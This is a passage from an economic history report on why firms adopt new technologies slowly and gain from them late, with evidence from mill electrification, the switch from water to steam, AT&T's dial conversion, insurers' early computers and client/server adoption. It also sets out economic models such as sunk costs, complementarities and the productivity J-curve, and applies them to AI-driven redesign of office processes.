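| Electricity with steam or water | about 1% higher | about 3% higher |

Neither figure for the mixed mills differs reliably from zero. On its face, this fits David and Wright's argument that old power equipment limited how much owners could gain from motors.

This comparison is weaker than the previous one, and Damron calls it only suggestive. It compares different mills instead of following each mill through its conversion. The mixed mills were also much larger, producing around 90 percent more than mills without electricity, while the fully electric mills produced about 40 percent more. The mixed mills may have been old and sprawling and would have lagged with any source of power. Some may have used very little electricity.

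The categories also describe where a mill's power came from, not how it reached the machines. A mill that bought all its power from a utility could still have used one big motor to turn its old line shafts, as the Ponemah mill in Connecticut had done decades earlier. So the table can't show that unit drive produced the gain and group drive didn't. It does suggest that mills that kept the old system running beside the new one got little of the gain.

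### Established plants in other industries

Damron also collected reports from 1915 to 1926 on factories in industries other than furniture and tobacco. Matching a factory's reports across years was difficult because owners often changed the name they reported under. One pottery appears as "Jug Town" in 1915 and as "W. M. Penland" in 1918.

Among all these factories, the electrified ones had about 48 percent more output per worker than the others, after allowing for size, capital, horsepower and the share of women employed. For the 1,140 plants that Damron could match between 1915 and 1920, comparing each plant before and after its conversion lowered the estimated gain to about 25 percent.

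Damron interprets that drop as a sign that established plants could replace a steam engine with electricity but could not get the full benefit without a thorough redesign or a new building. If so, established plants missed about half the gain. Another possible explanation is that better-run factories were more likely to have electricity in the first place, which inflated the 48 percent figure. These data can't separate the two explanations, and both are probably partly right. Even the smaller figure is a large gain for plants that were already operating.

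### Who electrified, and who did not

If motors paid this well, the delay by so many owners needs explaining. Damron had no figures for what conversion cost each factory, so the evidence on why owners delayed comes from which kinds of factory converted.

Cotton mills running on steam alone were about 8 percentage points more likely to electrify by the next report than those running on water alone. Water-powered mills paid almost nothing for each extra hour of power, so they had less to save. Larger mills were more likely to convert, probably because they could spread the fixed cost over more cloth. A mill's earlier productivity made no difference to whether it converted, which is some evidence that the best mills did not simply convert first.

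In the other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away were not. This reach is shorter than the 70 kilometres in Fiszbein and colleagues' study of large cities. Much of North Carolina had no transmission line nearby, so an owner who wanted electric motors had to generate the current on site.

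Money may have been another obstacle. In 1915, factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than factories owned by individuals. The difference falls to 9 points within the same industry and to 3 points after accounting for the capital invested. Damron sees this as a sign that small owners could not raise the funds, but the figures would be similar if small owners had less use for motors.

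New mills had the easiest choice, and after 1915 the great majority of them opened with electricity, well before most older mills had given up steam or water. Damron found that 19 of the 136 mills that opened after 1919 had no electricity. Three of the 19 had taken over existing factories, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. By 1929, cotton mills in North Carolina bought 77 percent of their power as electricity, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

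### The earlier switch from water to steam

The best records of old and new firms facing the same choice come from an earlier change in power source, the switch from water to steam. For *Gaining Steam*, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) digitised the surviving census returns of American lumber and flour mills for 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880. They collected about 80,000 entries from 689 counties and matched mills from one census to the next by name and place.

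Steam power spread mainly through new mills. In 1860, about 29 percent of the mills that had opened since the last census used steam, compared with 8 percent of the surviving mills that had previously used water. By 1880 the figures were roughly 47 and 12 percent. Of the steam-powered mills operating in 1880, 84 percent had opened during the previous ten years, and only 5 percent had converted from water in that time.

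Hornbeck and colleagues compared counties with strong and weak water power, which they calculated from the flow and fall of local rivers. Counties with weaker water power had fewer mills in 1850, but over the next decade the number of mills grew about 22 percent more there than elsewhere, and milling revenue grew 21 percent more. New mills accounted for the growth, while existing mills in those counties closed at a higher rate than those elsewhere.

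Mills did not last long, and only 2 percent of those active in 1880 had existed in 1850. With old mills and their equipment disappearing so quickly, the low rate of switching would seem unlikely to have delayed steam for long.

Hornbeck and colleagues attribute the delay to new mills that kept choosing water power over steam. They estimate that steam cut the cost of each extra unit of output by about 9 percent, but that its fixed running costs were about three times those of water, so a small new mill did better with water. If the mill later grew large enough for steam to suit it, its owner had already paid for a dam and a wheel, which were attached to the site and hard to sell. Switching meant giving up that investment. Meanwhile, new small mills were also choosing water, a pattern the researchers call "recurring lock-in". They estimate that in 1850 about a third of the mills that would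 have chosen steam if they were starting afresh were using water.

One study put the cost of switching at roughly two months of a typical mill's revenue, with money already sunk in water power making up more than 90 percent of it. That share depends on the study's assumption that the old waterworks had no resale value, which it did not estimate.

### How long did lock-in delay steam?

To estimate the delay, Hornbeck and colleagues built a simulation in which mill owners decide whether to open, close or change their power source, and adjusted it until it matched the records. They then varied the cost of switching. The simulation showed that 30 percent of mills would have used steam by 1854 if switching had been free, but not until 1877 if it had been impossible. Actual adoption ran about halfway between these two cases, closer to the impossible case in the early years and closer to the free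 one later.

Switching costs delayed steam by about a decade. An earlier version of *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives that figure directly. A short summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, also titled *Gaining Steam* (2024), instead says the change would have come "more than two decades earlier than it did". That longer figure appears to be the gap between the two hypothetical cases.

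Steam left incumbents worse off as a group. They gained the option of switching to it, but new competitors cost them more than the option was worth. Even so, an owner who kept the waterwheel may have been making a sensible choice. In the simulation, paying mills to scrap their waterworks wastes money unless each steam mill also makes its neighbours more productive, for example by adding to local knowledge of how to run an engine. Hornbeck and colleagues believe that it did, because revenue in counties with weak water power grew faster than the mills' own savings could explain, but something else could have caused the extra growth.

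Lock-in also depends on what the new technology costs to start using. Hornbeck and colleagues simulated two technologies that faced the same switching barriers and would each end up with half the market. The one with high fixed costs took 16 years to get close to that share, and the one with low fixed costs took one year. The researchers name large language models, the systems behind chatbots, among the recent technologies that small firms can use without a large fixed investment.

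The mills are an imperfect guide to electrification. Steam engines and waterwheels both turn a shaft, so the millers' work hardly changed when one replaced the other. The records show how investment in existing equipment slows a switch, but they contain almost nothing about the difficulty of reorganising a workplace. Matching mills by name can also exaggerate the part played by newcomers, because a mill that changed hands, changed its name and bought a steam engine would look like one closure and one new steam mill.

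### Slow to start or slow to gain?

In these studies, most of the delay came before adoption. The cotton mills saw gains within 14 years at most, and the industries near hydropower within one or two census intervals. Neither result fits the idea that a typical owner installed motors and then waited a generation to benefit. The records support David's other explanation for the lag, that owners had little reason to scrap plants that still worked. Steam-powered mills converted before water-powered ones, new mills electrified before old ones, and few millers abandoned a working water wheel.

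But quick gains for adopters make it harder to explain why national productivity surged in the 1920s and not in the 1910s, when motors spread almost as fast. Fiszbein and colleagues found that the advantage of industries near hydropower stopped growing after 1920, just as national productivity began to rise quickly.

The gains at individual plants also look too small to explain the surge. Suppose that a quarter of American factory capacity converted in the 1920s, which is about what the national figures show, and that each conversion raised total factor productivity by 9 percent, as in the cotton mills. That would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth that reached roughly 5 percent. Using the 25 percent gain in output per worker from the other established plants would raise the figure to about 0.6. This rough calculation mixes two measures of productivity, but it is close to Bakker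 and colleagues' estimate of how much manufacturing gained each year from using electricity.

Damron's 9 percent is a single average over the years after conversion, so it can't show whether a mill's gain kept growing as managers learned how to use the space the shafts had taken up. It also excludes new factories designed around motors and the customers they won from older rivals. In milling, new mills accounted for most of the spread of steam, while most older mills closed without ever changing their power source.

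## How large offices took up telephone switching machines and computers

There are few examples of established milling organisations that changed and survived, but there are more in office work. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) replaced its telephone operators with machines, and life insurers moved their paperwork from punched cards to computers. Both had procedures that employees, customers and regulators were used to, though neither had a factory floor to rearrange.

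### What depended on the telephone operator

AT&T was the largest American firm for most of the twentieth century and ran its telephone network through regional companies. To make a call, a customer spoke to an operator, who connected the two lines by plugging a cord into a switchboard. In the 1920s operators made up more than half of AT&T's workforce.

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. In the later version, callers turned a dial that sent electrical pulses to the exchange, the building where an area's lines met, and switches there connected the call. AT&T opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census returns to explain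 why the change from operators to automatic switches took about 90 years.

They argue that AT&T held off for the first 30 years because almost everything else it did depended on the operators. The operator who took a call also timed it and wrote the ticket for the bill. In a large city, she usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other customer. Other operators looked up numbers or sorted out wrong ones. Regulators approved prices that reflected the company's costs, and operators were the main cost that varied.

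AT&T had designed even its telephone numbers for operators. In a city with several exchanges, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. Callers could not dial a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T solved this by putting letters beside the digits, so that callers could dial a three-character code for the exchange.

Before converting an exchange, the local company had to supply new telephones and directories, rewire the exchange and sometimes put up a new building. It also needed mechanics for the machines and new ways to monitor calls and help confused callers. It hired temporary operators for jobs that would end within months. Companies converted big cities one exchange at a time, so AT&T had to develop switchboards that could pass calls between dial and manual exchanges. The companies used newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations to teach people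 to dial, and some customers resented having to place their own calls.

The operators' work was clearly tied to the rest of the business, but it is less clear how much of the 30-year delay this explains. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s produced neither real savings nor better service, according to an internal company history from 1937. The machines needed about another decade to match the operators' speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T began recommending them for large cities, and its engineers expected them to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent. A slow, error-prone switch would have delayed adoption at any telephone company, however simple its organisation. The archives show both technical and organisational problems, and Feigenbaum and Gross cannot determine how much of the delay each caused.

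### What happened when a town went over to dial

Newspapers announced each conversion to tell readers when to start dialling. Feigenbaum and Gross reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages and, with the help of an AT&T list, identified 688 cities that had begun converting by April 1940. They then used the censuses of 1910 to 1940 to see how the telephone workforce changed. They focused on cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually converted at once. Of these, they compared the 261 that converted before the 1940 census with about 2,600 others.

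The number of operators fell by about 36 percent after conversion according to the paper's results table, or nearly 50 percent according to its text. In 1917, engineers had expected a much larger fall than either figure. Companies still needed operators for long-distance calls and enquiries. Younger operators lost a larger share of their jobs than older ones. Telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, and fewer electricians. They also employed slightly more managers, and the number of workers per manager fell by about 13 (the sample average was 22).

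This is good evidence that dial service changed how the companies organised their work, but weaker evidence that the old arrangements delayed conversion, because the same changes would have followed conversion either way.

Much of the harm fell on the existing operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced individual women from one census to the next. Those who were operators when dial arrived were more likely, a decade later, to have lower-paying occupations or no job. Young women who came after them were as likely to find work as before, because clerical and service jobs grew.

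### Why small towns waited until the 1970s

Once AT&T had a dial switching system that worked, it still took 59 years to install it everywhere. Dial service reached 32 percent of the network's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work, but not for long enough to explain the whole delay.

City size is a much better predictor of dial adoption. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. Cities where more young women already had jobs did not convert any sooner, although AT&T had also complained that it couldn't find enough suitable young women to hire.

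Feigenbaum and Gross explain the effect of size by counting connections. An exchange with *n* customers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about two million for 2,000 customers and more than a billion for 45,000. They assume that the cost of manual service grows in proportion to this number, so a town ten times as large would save about a hundred times as much by automating.

This assumption is probably too strong. Operators' work depended on the number of calls, and people don't each make ten times as many calls because their town is ten times as large. Each call did become harder to connect as towns grew, since operators had more switchboard positions to reach and more exchanges to remember. But the telephone industry employed 12.7 workers per million calls in both 1907 and 1922, though by 1922 it had more than twice as many telephones and still almost no dial service. These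 totals include linemen and clerks, and they mix cities with villages, so costs may still have risen steeply in the largest cities. A simpler explanation may be enough for most towns. An automatic exchange was expensive, and a small town had few calls over which to spread the cost.

Some of the first buyers of Strowger's telephone switch, however, were small independent companies in rural areas, where staffing a switchboard all night was difficult. Automation could evidently be worthwhile even for a small company if the alternative was no service at night.

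AT&T's monopoly may also explain its slow automation, since no competitor could win its customers by automating first. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this mattered much, because regulators let telephone companies raise prices to cover new equipment, which gave AT&T a reason to invest. They also point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows how fast a company with strong competitors would have automated.

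### Life insurers and their first computers

A life insurer's work is much closer to the claims process in the opening example. Yates (1993), in *From Tabulators to Early Computers in the U.S. Life Insurance Industry*, describes information as the industry's only product. Since the 1890s, insurers had used tabulating machines, which sorted and added up data punched into cards. After the Second World War, they had more policies to handle and trouble finding clerks.

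The first insurer to commit to a computer gained little from being early. Edmund Berkeley, a methods analyst at Prudential, persuaded the company to back a small firm that was developing the Univac, one of the first commercial computers. Prudential signed a purchase contract in 1948 for delivery in 1950, but the developer kept missing its deadlines. The office-equipment maker Remington Rand bought the firm in 1950 and then forced Prudential to give up the contract because the agreed price of $150,000 was far too low. Prudential did not order a computer from IBM until 1953.

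Meanwhile, the Society of Actuaries had set up a committee to study what insurers could do with computers. The committee first considered statistical calculations, such as death rates, but found that these would not keep a computer busy. Using computers to send out premium bills offered much larger savings. In 1952 the committee proposed that insurers stop dividing billing between departments and merge the records, replacing ten cards and files with three cards. Yates points out that much of the gain came from this merger rather than from the computer itself. The committee's chairman, Malvin Davis of Metropolitan Life, called in 1953 for "a basic reengineering of present procedures".

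When Metropolitan Life, the world's largest life insurer, received its first Univac in 1954, it used the computer for actuarial statistics, the job that Davis's committee had thought too small. The managers chose this job because a delay in the statistics would not affect policyholders, and because they wanted to find out whether they could trust magnetic tape before putting important records on it. The computer would also replace tabulating equipment that rented for $225,000 a year, so they expected it to pay for itself in four years without any redesign.

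Franklin Life received its Univac later the same year. It had about 1 percent as many policies as Metropolitan Life, so no single job could justify the expense. The company merged twelve files into two and used the computer for billing, dividends, agents' commissions and several other tasks. It also expected to recover the cost in four years and save large sums each year after that.

The giant insurer had less reason to redesign its work because speeding up one old step was already profitable. It also had less spare computer capacity, since a single job for 44.5 million policies could fill the machine. Two other early buyers fit the pattern loosely: John Hancock, the fifth-largest life insurer, began with one kind of bill, and the mid-sized Pacific Mutual came close to the committee's full plan. A British insurance manager noticed the same difference between large and small American firms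 in 1963. But these are only a handful of companies, and Franklin Life was unusual. Its insurance in force had grown by 1,100 percent between 1939 and 1952, so its old system may have been close to failing anyway.

Most insurers avoided the disruption by choosing a computer that resembled what they had. IBM's 650 read punched cards, and IBM already supplied most of the industry's tabulating machines. An early 1959 publication listed 57 IBM 650s at insurance companies and seven full-sized Univacs. The committee had wanted to keep a readable card for each policy because nobody knew whether courts and state insurance departments would accept records on magnetic tape. A new insurer would have faced the same legal doubt, so switching barriers don't explain this part of the delay.

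In 1964 life insurers still used computers most often for premium billing, though by then they more often combined it with related jobs. A US Labor Department study found that growth in office staff at computerised insurers slowed from 4.2 to 2.4 percent a year between 1954 and 1964. Output per worker probably rose, since the companies were handling more business with fewer additional clerks. But Yates's account doesn't compare them with insurers that had no computers, and it doesn't measure productivity.

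The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, redesigned more of its work when it began computerising tax returns in the 1960s. Feigenbaum and Gross recount that it introduced a new identification system for taxpayers, moved work from local branches to central offices and reviewed the functions of the whole agency. A 1964 government report called this a "total systems approach". The agency could hardly have kept its old methods, because it received more returns every year and the tax code kept getting more complicated.

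### The re-engineering movement

Davis's recommendation became famous 37 years later, when the management consultant Michael Hammer put it more bluntly in *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate* (1990). Hammer argued that companies had spent years streamlining and automating their old processes without getting the dramatic improvements they needed, and that they should redesign the processes first. Davenport and Short (1990), in *The New Industrial Engineering*, made a parallel case for using information technology to redesign processes.

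According to *Business Process Reengineering*, a university summary, two of Hammer's principles are to collect information once, at the source, and to let the people who do the work make the decisions, with controls built into the process. The rebuilt claims process in the opening example follows both.

One of Hammer's examples was Mutual Benefit Life, an insurer whose applications passed through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people. A typical application took between five and 25 days. The company then gave each application to a single case manager with a computer, and the usual time fell to between two and five days. Hammer chose the example to illustrate an argument, and we can't tell from one firm's figures how often such a redesign works. Mutual Benefit collapsed in 1991 because of losses on real estate.

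A retrospective in the magazine strategy+business traces the idea's methods to older management thinkers such as W. Edwards Deming. It also says that redesign can "work miracles", especially in companies whose departments have become isolated from one another. This is the magazine's judgement and is not based on a count of successes and failures.

The often-quoted claim that 70 percent of re-engineering projects fail comes from Hammer himself. In their 1993 book *Reengineering the Corporation*, Hammer and James Champy estimated that 50 to 70 percent of organisations that tried re-engineering did not get the dramatic results they intended. They called the estimate unscientific, and it did not come from a survey. It also compared results with very high ambitions, so a company that set out to cut processing time by 80 percent and managed 30 would count as a failure. Hammer later objected that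 people had turned the remark into a general rule, and wrote that re-engineering has no inherent failure rate.

So the figure is nearly worthless as a forecast for a firm that plans to redesign its work around AI. That doesn't mean most projects succeeded. Companies used the word "re-engineering" for anything from a careful redesign to a round of layoffs, so a meaningful rate would be hard to calculate.

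### Which computer users moved last

In the 1980s, large organisations kept their main records on mainframes, big central computers that staff used through simple terminals. Client/server systems divided the work between desktop personal computers and smaller shared machines called servers. Some advocates of re-engineering saw networked computers as a way to cut bureaucracy. One theory in the trade press was that the most complicated offices would switch to client/server first because they were the unhappiest with their mainframes.

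Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, tested this theory and several others. They used annual surveys to follow 12,545 sites until 1994. All of the sites had a mainframe in 1989, and they made up well over half of such sites in the United States. By 1994 about 60 percent had bought some server equipment, under the broader of two definitions. Only 1,857, or 15 percent, removed their last mainframe while they were in the survey. Many of the others ran both systems.

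The order was the opposite of what the theory predicted. Sites that did scientific and engineering calculations, in industries such as oil and chemicals, started first. Insurers, banks, and state and local governments were among the last. A site that relied on standard business software, or that had written much of its own complicated software, took at least 25 percent longer to start than a typical scientific site.

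Complexity, rather than size, affected when a site switched. Neither having more powerful mainframes nor having more than one made a clear difference. People who blame slow change on an organisation being "too big" may therefore be wrong, and the AT&T case shows that size can speed up change by making automation worth the cost.

Bresnahan and Greenstein also tested two common explanations for delay. The first was that computer makers had made it hard for their customers to switch. Sites that used a lot of software from their mainframe's maker did start later, but they did not clearly finish later. The second was that computer departments obstructed change to protect their own positions. Sites with complicated home-made software also started later but finished no later, whereas obstruction should have delayed the finish too. Bresnahan and Greenstein conclude that the main obstacle was "co-invention",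 the work that users must do themselves to fit a new technology to their organisation. For a bank, this might mean redefining jobs and changing how it deals with customers, as well as writing new programs.

Bresnahan and Greenstein, however, could see only which computers and software a site had, and had to infer why it kept its mainframe. A bank might have done so because the mainframe was still more reliable for handling large numbers of transactions, as they acknowledge. Organisational difficulty and a sensible preference for the old machine would look much alike in these data. The survey also left out new sites that had never owned a mainframe, so it can't show how much faster an entrant would have moved.

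If co-invention was the main obstacle, offices may be slower to reorganise than factories were, as Bresnahan thought. Factories could copy one another's layouts, but office work varies much more between organisations. He told Stanford News that making airplanes and making bicycles are more alike than Wal-Mart and Stanford are.

### Computers and the organisation of work

In a 2002 study of a broader set of large firms, Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt showed that using information technology productively also involved other investments, including changes in organisation.

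Brynjolfsson and Hitt also studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, the growth in output associated with extra computers was about what one would expect from any equipment of the same cost. Over five to seven years, it was up to five times as large. They attribute the difference to complementary investment that firms made in the intervening years, which the productivity figures did not count as an input.

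Part of the increase could instead be statistical, because errors in measuring a firm's computers blur one-year changes more than seven-year changes. Firms that were already doing well may also have kept buying computers. The 527-firm comparison did not measure the reorganisation directly. Still, the estimate covers many industries, and five to seven years is much shorter than the four decades usually cited for electricity.

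### Incumbents with time to spare

AT&T and the insurers succeeded in the end, but they were under unusually little pressure to move quickly. AT&T's share of American telephones rose from 51 percent in 1907 to 79 percent in 1932, while most of its exchanges were still manual. It had bought many of its rivals and refused to connect others to its network. Life insurance was a growing business in the 1950s, and Yates notes that an insurer's choice of technology did not typically affect its survival.

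How long the change took depends on what counts as finishing. Franklin Life merged its files within a few years of ordering a computer, but a decade after the first machines arrived, the insurance industry still used them mostly for billing. AT&T took 59 years to convert every exchange to automatic switching, though most of its telephones had dials after about 20. These are long periods for a firm with competitors, but nobody could open a rival network beside an AT&T exchange and undercut it with automatic switches. Old water mills did face roughly that kind of competition from newcomers with steam engines.

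## Why a new technology can pay little inside an old process

Metropolitan Life used its first Univac for one statistical job and did not change premium billing, where the larger savings were. Economists have several explanations for why a working machine can add so little to an old process, and why a sensible manager may still keep that process. More than one explanation can apply to the same firm, but they lead to different predictions, so evidence can count against one without ruling out another.

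### Bottlenecks

A complicated insurance claim might spend 10 eight-hour days in the office, with somebody working on it for only 5 of those 80 hours. If an AI tool cuts drafting from 2 hours to half an hour, the insurer saves 30 percent of the labour but only 1.9 percent of the elapsed time (1.5 hours out of 80). Even instant drafting would cut the elapsed time by only 2.5 percent. The insurer also can't settle more claims than the supervisor can approve, however fast the handlers draft.

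The 1.9 percent figure applies only if files don't queue for drafting. A handler who needs 2 hours per draft can finish 4 a day. If an average of 3.6 files arrive each day at irregular times, a standard queueing formula puts the average time at that step, including waiting and drafting, at 1 ÷ (4 − 3.6), or 2.5 days. At half an hour per draft, the handler can finish 16 a day, and the average falls to 1 ÷ (16 − 3.6) of a day, or about 40 minutes. The tool then removes more than two of the ten days, or nearly 25 percent of the elapsed time instead of 1.9 percent, so the saving depends on where the files wait.

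The bottleneck explanation would look wrong if AI sped up a step that had no queue, the hand-offs stayed the same, and customers still got their money about 30 percent sooner.

### Sunk costs

Bottlenecks don't explain why an owner would keep a slow process instead of rebuilding it, but past spending can. Suppose an old plant has a full cost of 100 per unit of output, including 10 to recover the money spent building it. That money is gone whether or not the plant runs, so keeping it running costs 90. A new plant designed around the new technology has a full cost of 95, so the owner saves 5 per unit by keeping the old one.

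An entrant has to build a plant either way, so it chooses the new kind, at a full cost of 95 per unit, over the old kind, at 100. The incumbent already has an old plant that costs only 90 per unit to run, so waiting is cheaper for it than rebuilding. Even if competition from entrants pushes the price down to 95, the old plant still earns 5 more per unit than it costs to run. The incumbent should rebuild when the old plant wears out, or earlier if the full cost of a new one falls below 90.

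A cheap improvement to an old plant can delay its replacement. If the incumbent adds an AI tool that lowers its running cost from 90 to 87 per unit, it gains 3 per unit immediately, but rebuilding then pays only if a new plant costs less than 87 per unit, rather than 90. A software subscription costs far less than a new claims system, so a firm can easily buy the tool and put off the redesign.

Sunk costs justify keeping an old system only while it is cheap to run. An insurer that pays a shrinking group of specialists to maintain a 40-year-old program may have a running cost well above 95, in which case its past spending is no reason to keep the program. The sunk-cost explanation would be wrong if incumbents replaced worn-out systems with the old design even when the new one had a lower total cost. It would also be wrong if entrants, who have nothing to scrap, adopted the new design as slowly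 as incumbents. It only partly fits the water mills, because many people who built new mills also chose water power.

### Changes that pay only together

Rebuilding can also look unattractive because each part of it loses money when tried alone. In *Complementarities and Systems* (1994), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts define activities as complements if doing more of some raises the return to doing more of the others. The table applies this idea to an invented insurer and shows changes in annual profit in millions of dollars.

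| | Keep the old process | Redesign the process |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 0 | −3 |
| **With AI** | −2 | +6 |

AI alone loses 2 because the insurer pays for software and the time saved disappears into the supervisor's queue. Redesign alone loses 3, because removing approvals without software to check the claims leads to wrong payments. Together they gain 6. Adding AI therefore changes profit by −2 in the old process and by +9 in the redesigned one. In symbols, with *f* for profit, the two changes are complements if

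*f*(both) − *f*(redesign only) ≥ *f*(AI only) − *f*(neither)

A careful manager who tests one change at a time would reject both changes. Even a manager who understands the whole table can't change everything on the same day. Milgrom and Roberts point out that reform in stages may worsen results at first, which can lead a firm to abandon it. They used this reasoning to explain why foreign attempts to copy single Japanese business practices often disappointed, while some attempts to copy many at once succeeded.

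A lower price for the technology can remove the trap. If AI became $3 million a year cheaper, the insurer would gain $1 million a year from AI alone and $9 million from AI combined with the redesign. It could then buy the software at a small profit and redesign later for another $8 million a year. A modest return from a first AI project could therefore be followed by a large gain or by no further gain.

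The payoffs in this explanation are easy to make up but hard to measure. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a study of European firms between 1992 and 1996, found that high-performing firms were making more organisational changes than low-performing ones, and different ones. But strong firms can afford more changes, so the pattern might exist even if each change raised profits on its own. Athey and Stern (1998) explain in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* that a better test needs something that pushes firms into one practice for reasons unrelated to how much they would gain from it. For example, a regulator might force insurers in some states to simplify approvals. If AI then raised profits equally in the simplified and the unchanged insurers, AI and simpler approvals would not be complements.

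### Investment that the accounts leave out

Redesign also takes staff time, and official statistics mostly fail to count what that time produces. The resulting error has a predictable shape, according to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*. They start from an equation for everything that an economy makes:

*Y* + *φI*ᵤ = *A*\* × *F*\*(*K*, *U*, *L*)

On the left, *Y* is measured output and *φI*ᵤ is the value of new intangible investment, such as training and redesigned procedures. On the right, *K* is measured capital, *L* is labour, *U* is the stock of intangible assets built up so far, *F*\* is the function that turns these inputs into output, and *A*\* is true total factor productivity. The usual statistics omit *φI*ᵤ from output and *U* from inputs.

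Let *η* be the share of true output that consists of unmeasured investment. The error in measured productivity growth is then

measured growth − true growth = −*η*(*s*ₖ*g*ₖ + *s*ₗ*g*ₗ) + (1 − *η*)*s*ᵤ*g*ᵤ + *g*₍₁₋η₎

*g* is a growth rate, and *s* is the amount paid to an input as a share of measured output. The first term lowers measured growth because some of the added capital and labour goes into making unmeasured assets. The second raises it because those assets help to produce measured output. The third is negative while the unmeasured share of output is rising. The negative terms usually dominate early in a transition and the positive ones later, so measured productivity dips and then climbs, a pattern called the productivity J-curve.

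Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. Five of them spend two years redesigning the firm's process and then return to production. With the new process, the 100 workers make 102 units a year.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Measured output | Growth in measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | −5% |
| 2 | 5 | 95 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 102 | +7.4% |
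| 4 | 0 | 102 | 0% |

In the first year, the firm makes 95 units of product and, valued at cost, 5 units of redesign. True output is still 100, so the fall in measured productivity comes entirely from the third term of the equation. In the third year, about 5 points of the jump come from the returning workers and 2 from the new process. If the statistics counted that process as an asset, productivity growth would be zero throughout. The firm gave up 10 units of output for an asset that yields 2 a year, so it needs five years to make up the loss.

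If the redesign had failed, measured output would have been 95, 95 and then 100. The first two years are the same as when the redesign succeeds, so a dip after adopting AI is not evidence that a rise will follow.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the error for the United States by inferring hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its measured assets are worth, the excess may reflect assets missing from its accounts. Among listed American companies, each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with roughly one further dollar of hidden assets. For computer hardware and software, the researchers lacked comparable company data and assumed that each dollar was associated with $10 of market value. An earlier study had estimated about $12, with a wide margin of error.

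On that assumption, total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure at the end of 2017. The correction depends heavily on the $10 and shrinks if the value is smaller. Share prices also reflect investors' optimism and any monopoly profits they expect, whereas the model assumes perfect competition. So the 15.9 percent is better treated as an illustration of how large the error could be than as a measurement.

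The correction doesn't explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004 either. Official growth fell from 1.63 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 to 0.40 percent between 2005 and 2017. Corrected growth fell slightly more, from 2.20 to 0.71 percent, because firms had also been making hidden investments in the earlier period.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated that, for AI to explain the weak growth of American output around 2017, firms would have needed about $107 billion of unmeasured investment that year, or 2.7 to 4.1 times their visible spending on AI. They thought that ratio was plausible, but judged that AI's actual effect on the statistics was small at the time.

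The J-curve explanation would be doubtful if firms that had assigned staff to redesign their processes showed no rise in productivity after several years, or if productivity dipped just as much at firms that had redesigned nothing. Researchers can check for both using records of individual plants before and after they adopted AI.

### Knowledge built into the old organisation

Some of what a firm knows is useful only while the old arrangement lasts. In a 1990 article, *Architectural Innovation*, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark distinguished knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together. They argued that firms build the second kind into their departments, their communication habits and the problems that engineers learn to look for. A change that rearranges the components without altering them can therefore defeat an experienced firm that hasn't noticed what changed.

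Henderson and Clark's evidence came from makers of the machines that align patterns on silicon wafers to make computer chips. Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for one generation of these machines in 1973. The next generation used similar components but kept a small gap between the patterned mask and the wafer, which changed how the parts had to work together. When Canon introduced a successful machine of this kind, Kasper's engineers examined it and judged it a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981. The history covers a single industry, and Henderson and Clark were reconstructing engineers' beliefs after the firm had failed, but it is a clear case of engineers' expertise keeping them from seeing a problem.

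Old habits on the factory floor can also limit the gains from new technology. *The Matrix of Change*, an article by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, describes a medical-products company under the name MacroMed. *Beyond Computation*, a 2000 essay by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, recounts that the company bought machines that could switch quickly between products. Workers kept them running on one product for as long as possible, because stopping to switch had been expensive on the old equipment. Management eventually moved the new machines to a separate site with younger, hand-picked employees.

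An insurer could also set up a separate unit, but that arrangement may not last. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) examines why it didn't work for long at IBM, which dominated mainframes before it sold personal computers, or at Microsoft, which dominated personal-computer software before it made a web browser. As the new businesses grew, they had to share important assets with the old ones. For instance, IBM's name was on both kinds of computer, so a mistake in one business could lose it customers in the other. The paper concludes that sharing led to severe conflict and that both companies gave the old business control, which crippled the new one. Two companies can't show how often this happens, and both had unusually valuable old businesses to protect.

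Experience with an old process can also delay a switch, even when everyone understands the new technology. Suppose an experienced claims office settles 110 claims a week. With a redesigned process, it would settle 90 a week in the first year, 110 in the second and 130 in the third. If it switches, it settles about 1,000 fewer claims in the first year and doesn't make them up until the end of the third. A new firm that would settle only 70 a week in its first year with the old process does better with the redesigned one from the start.

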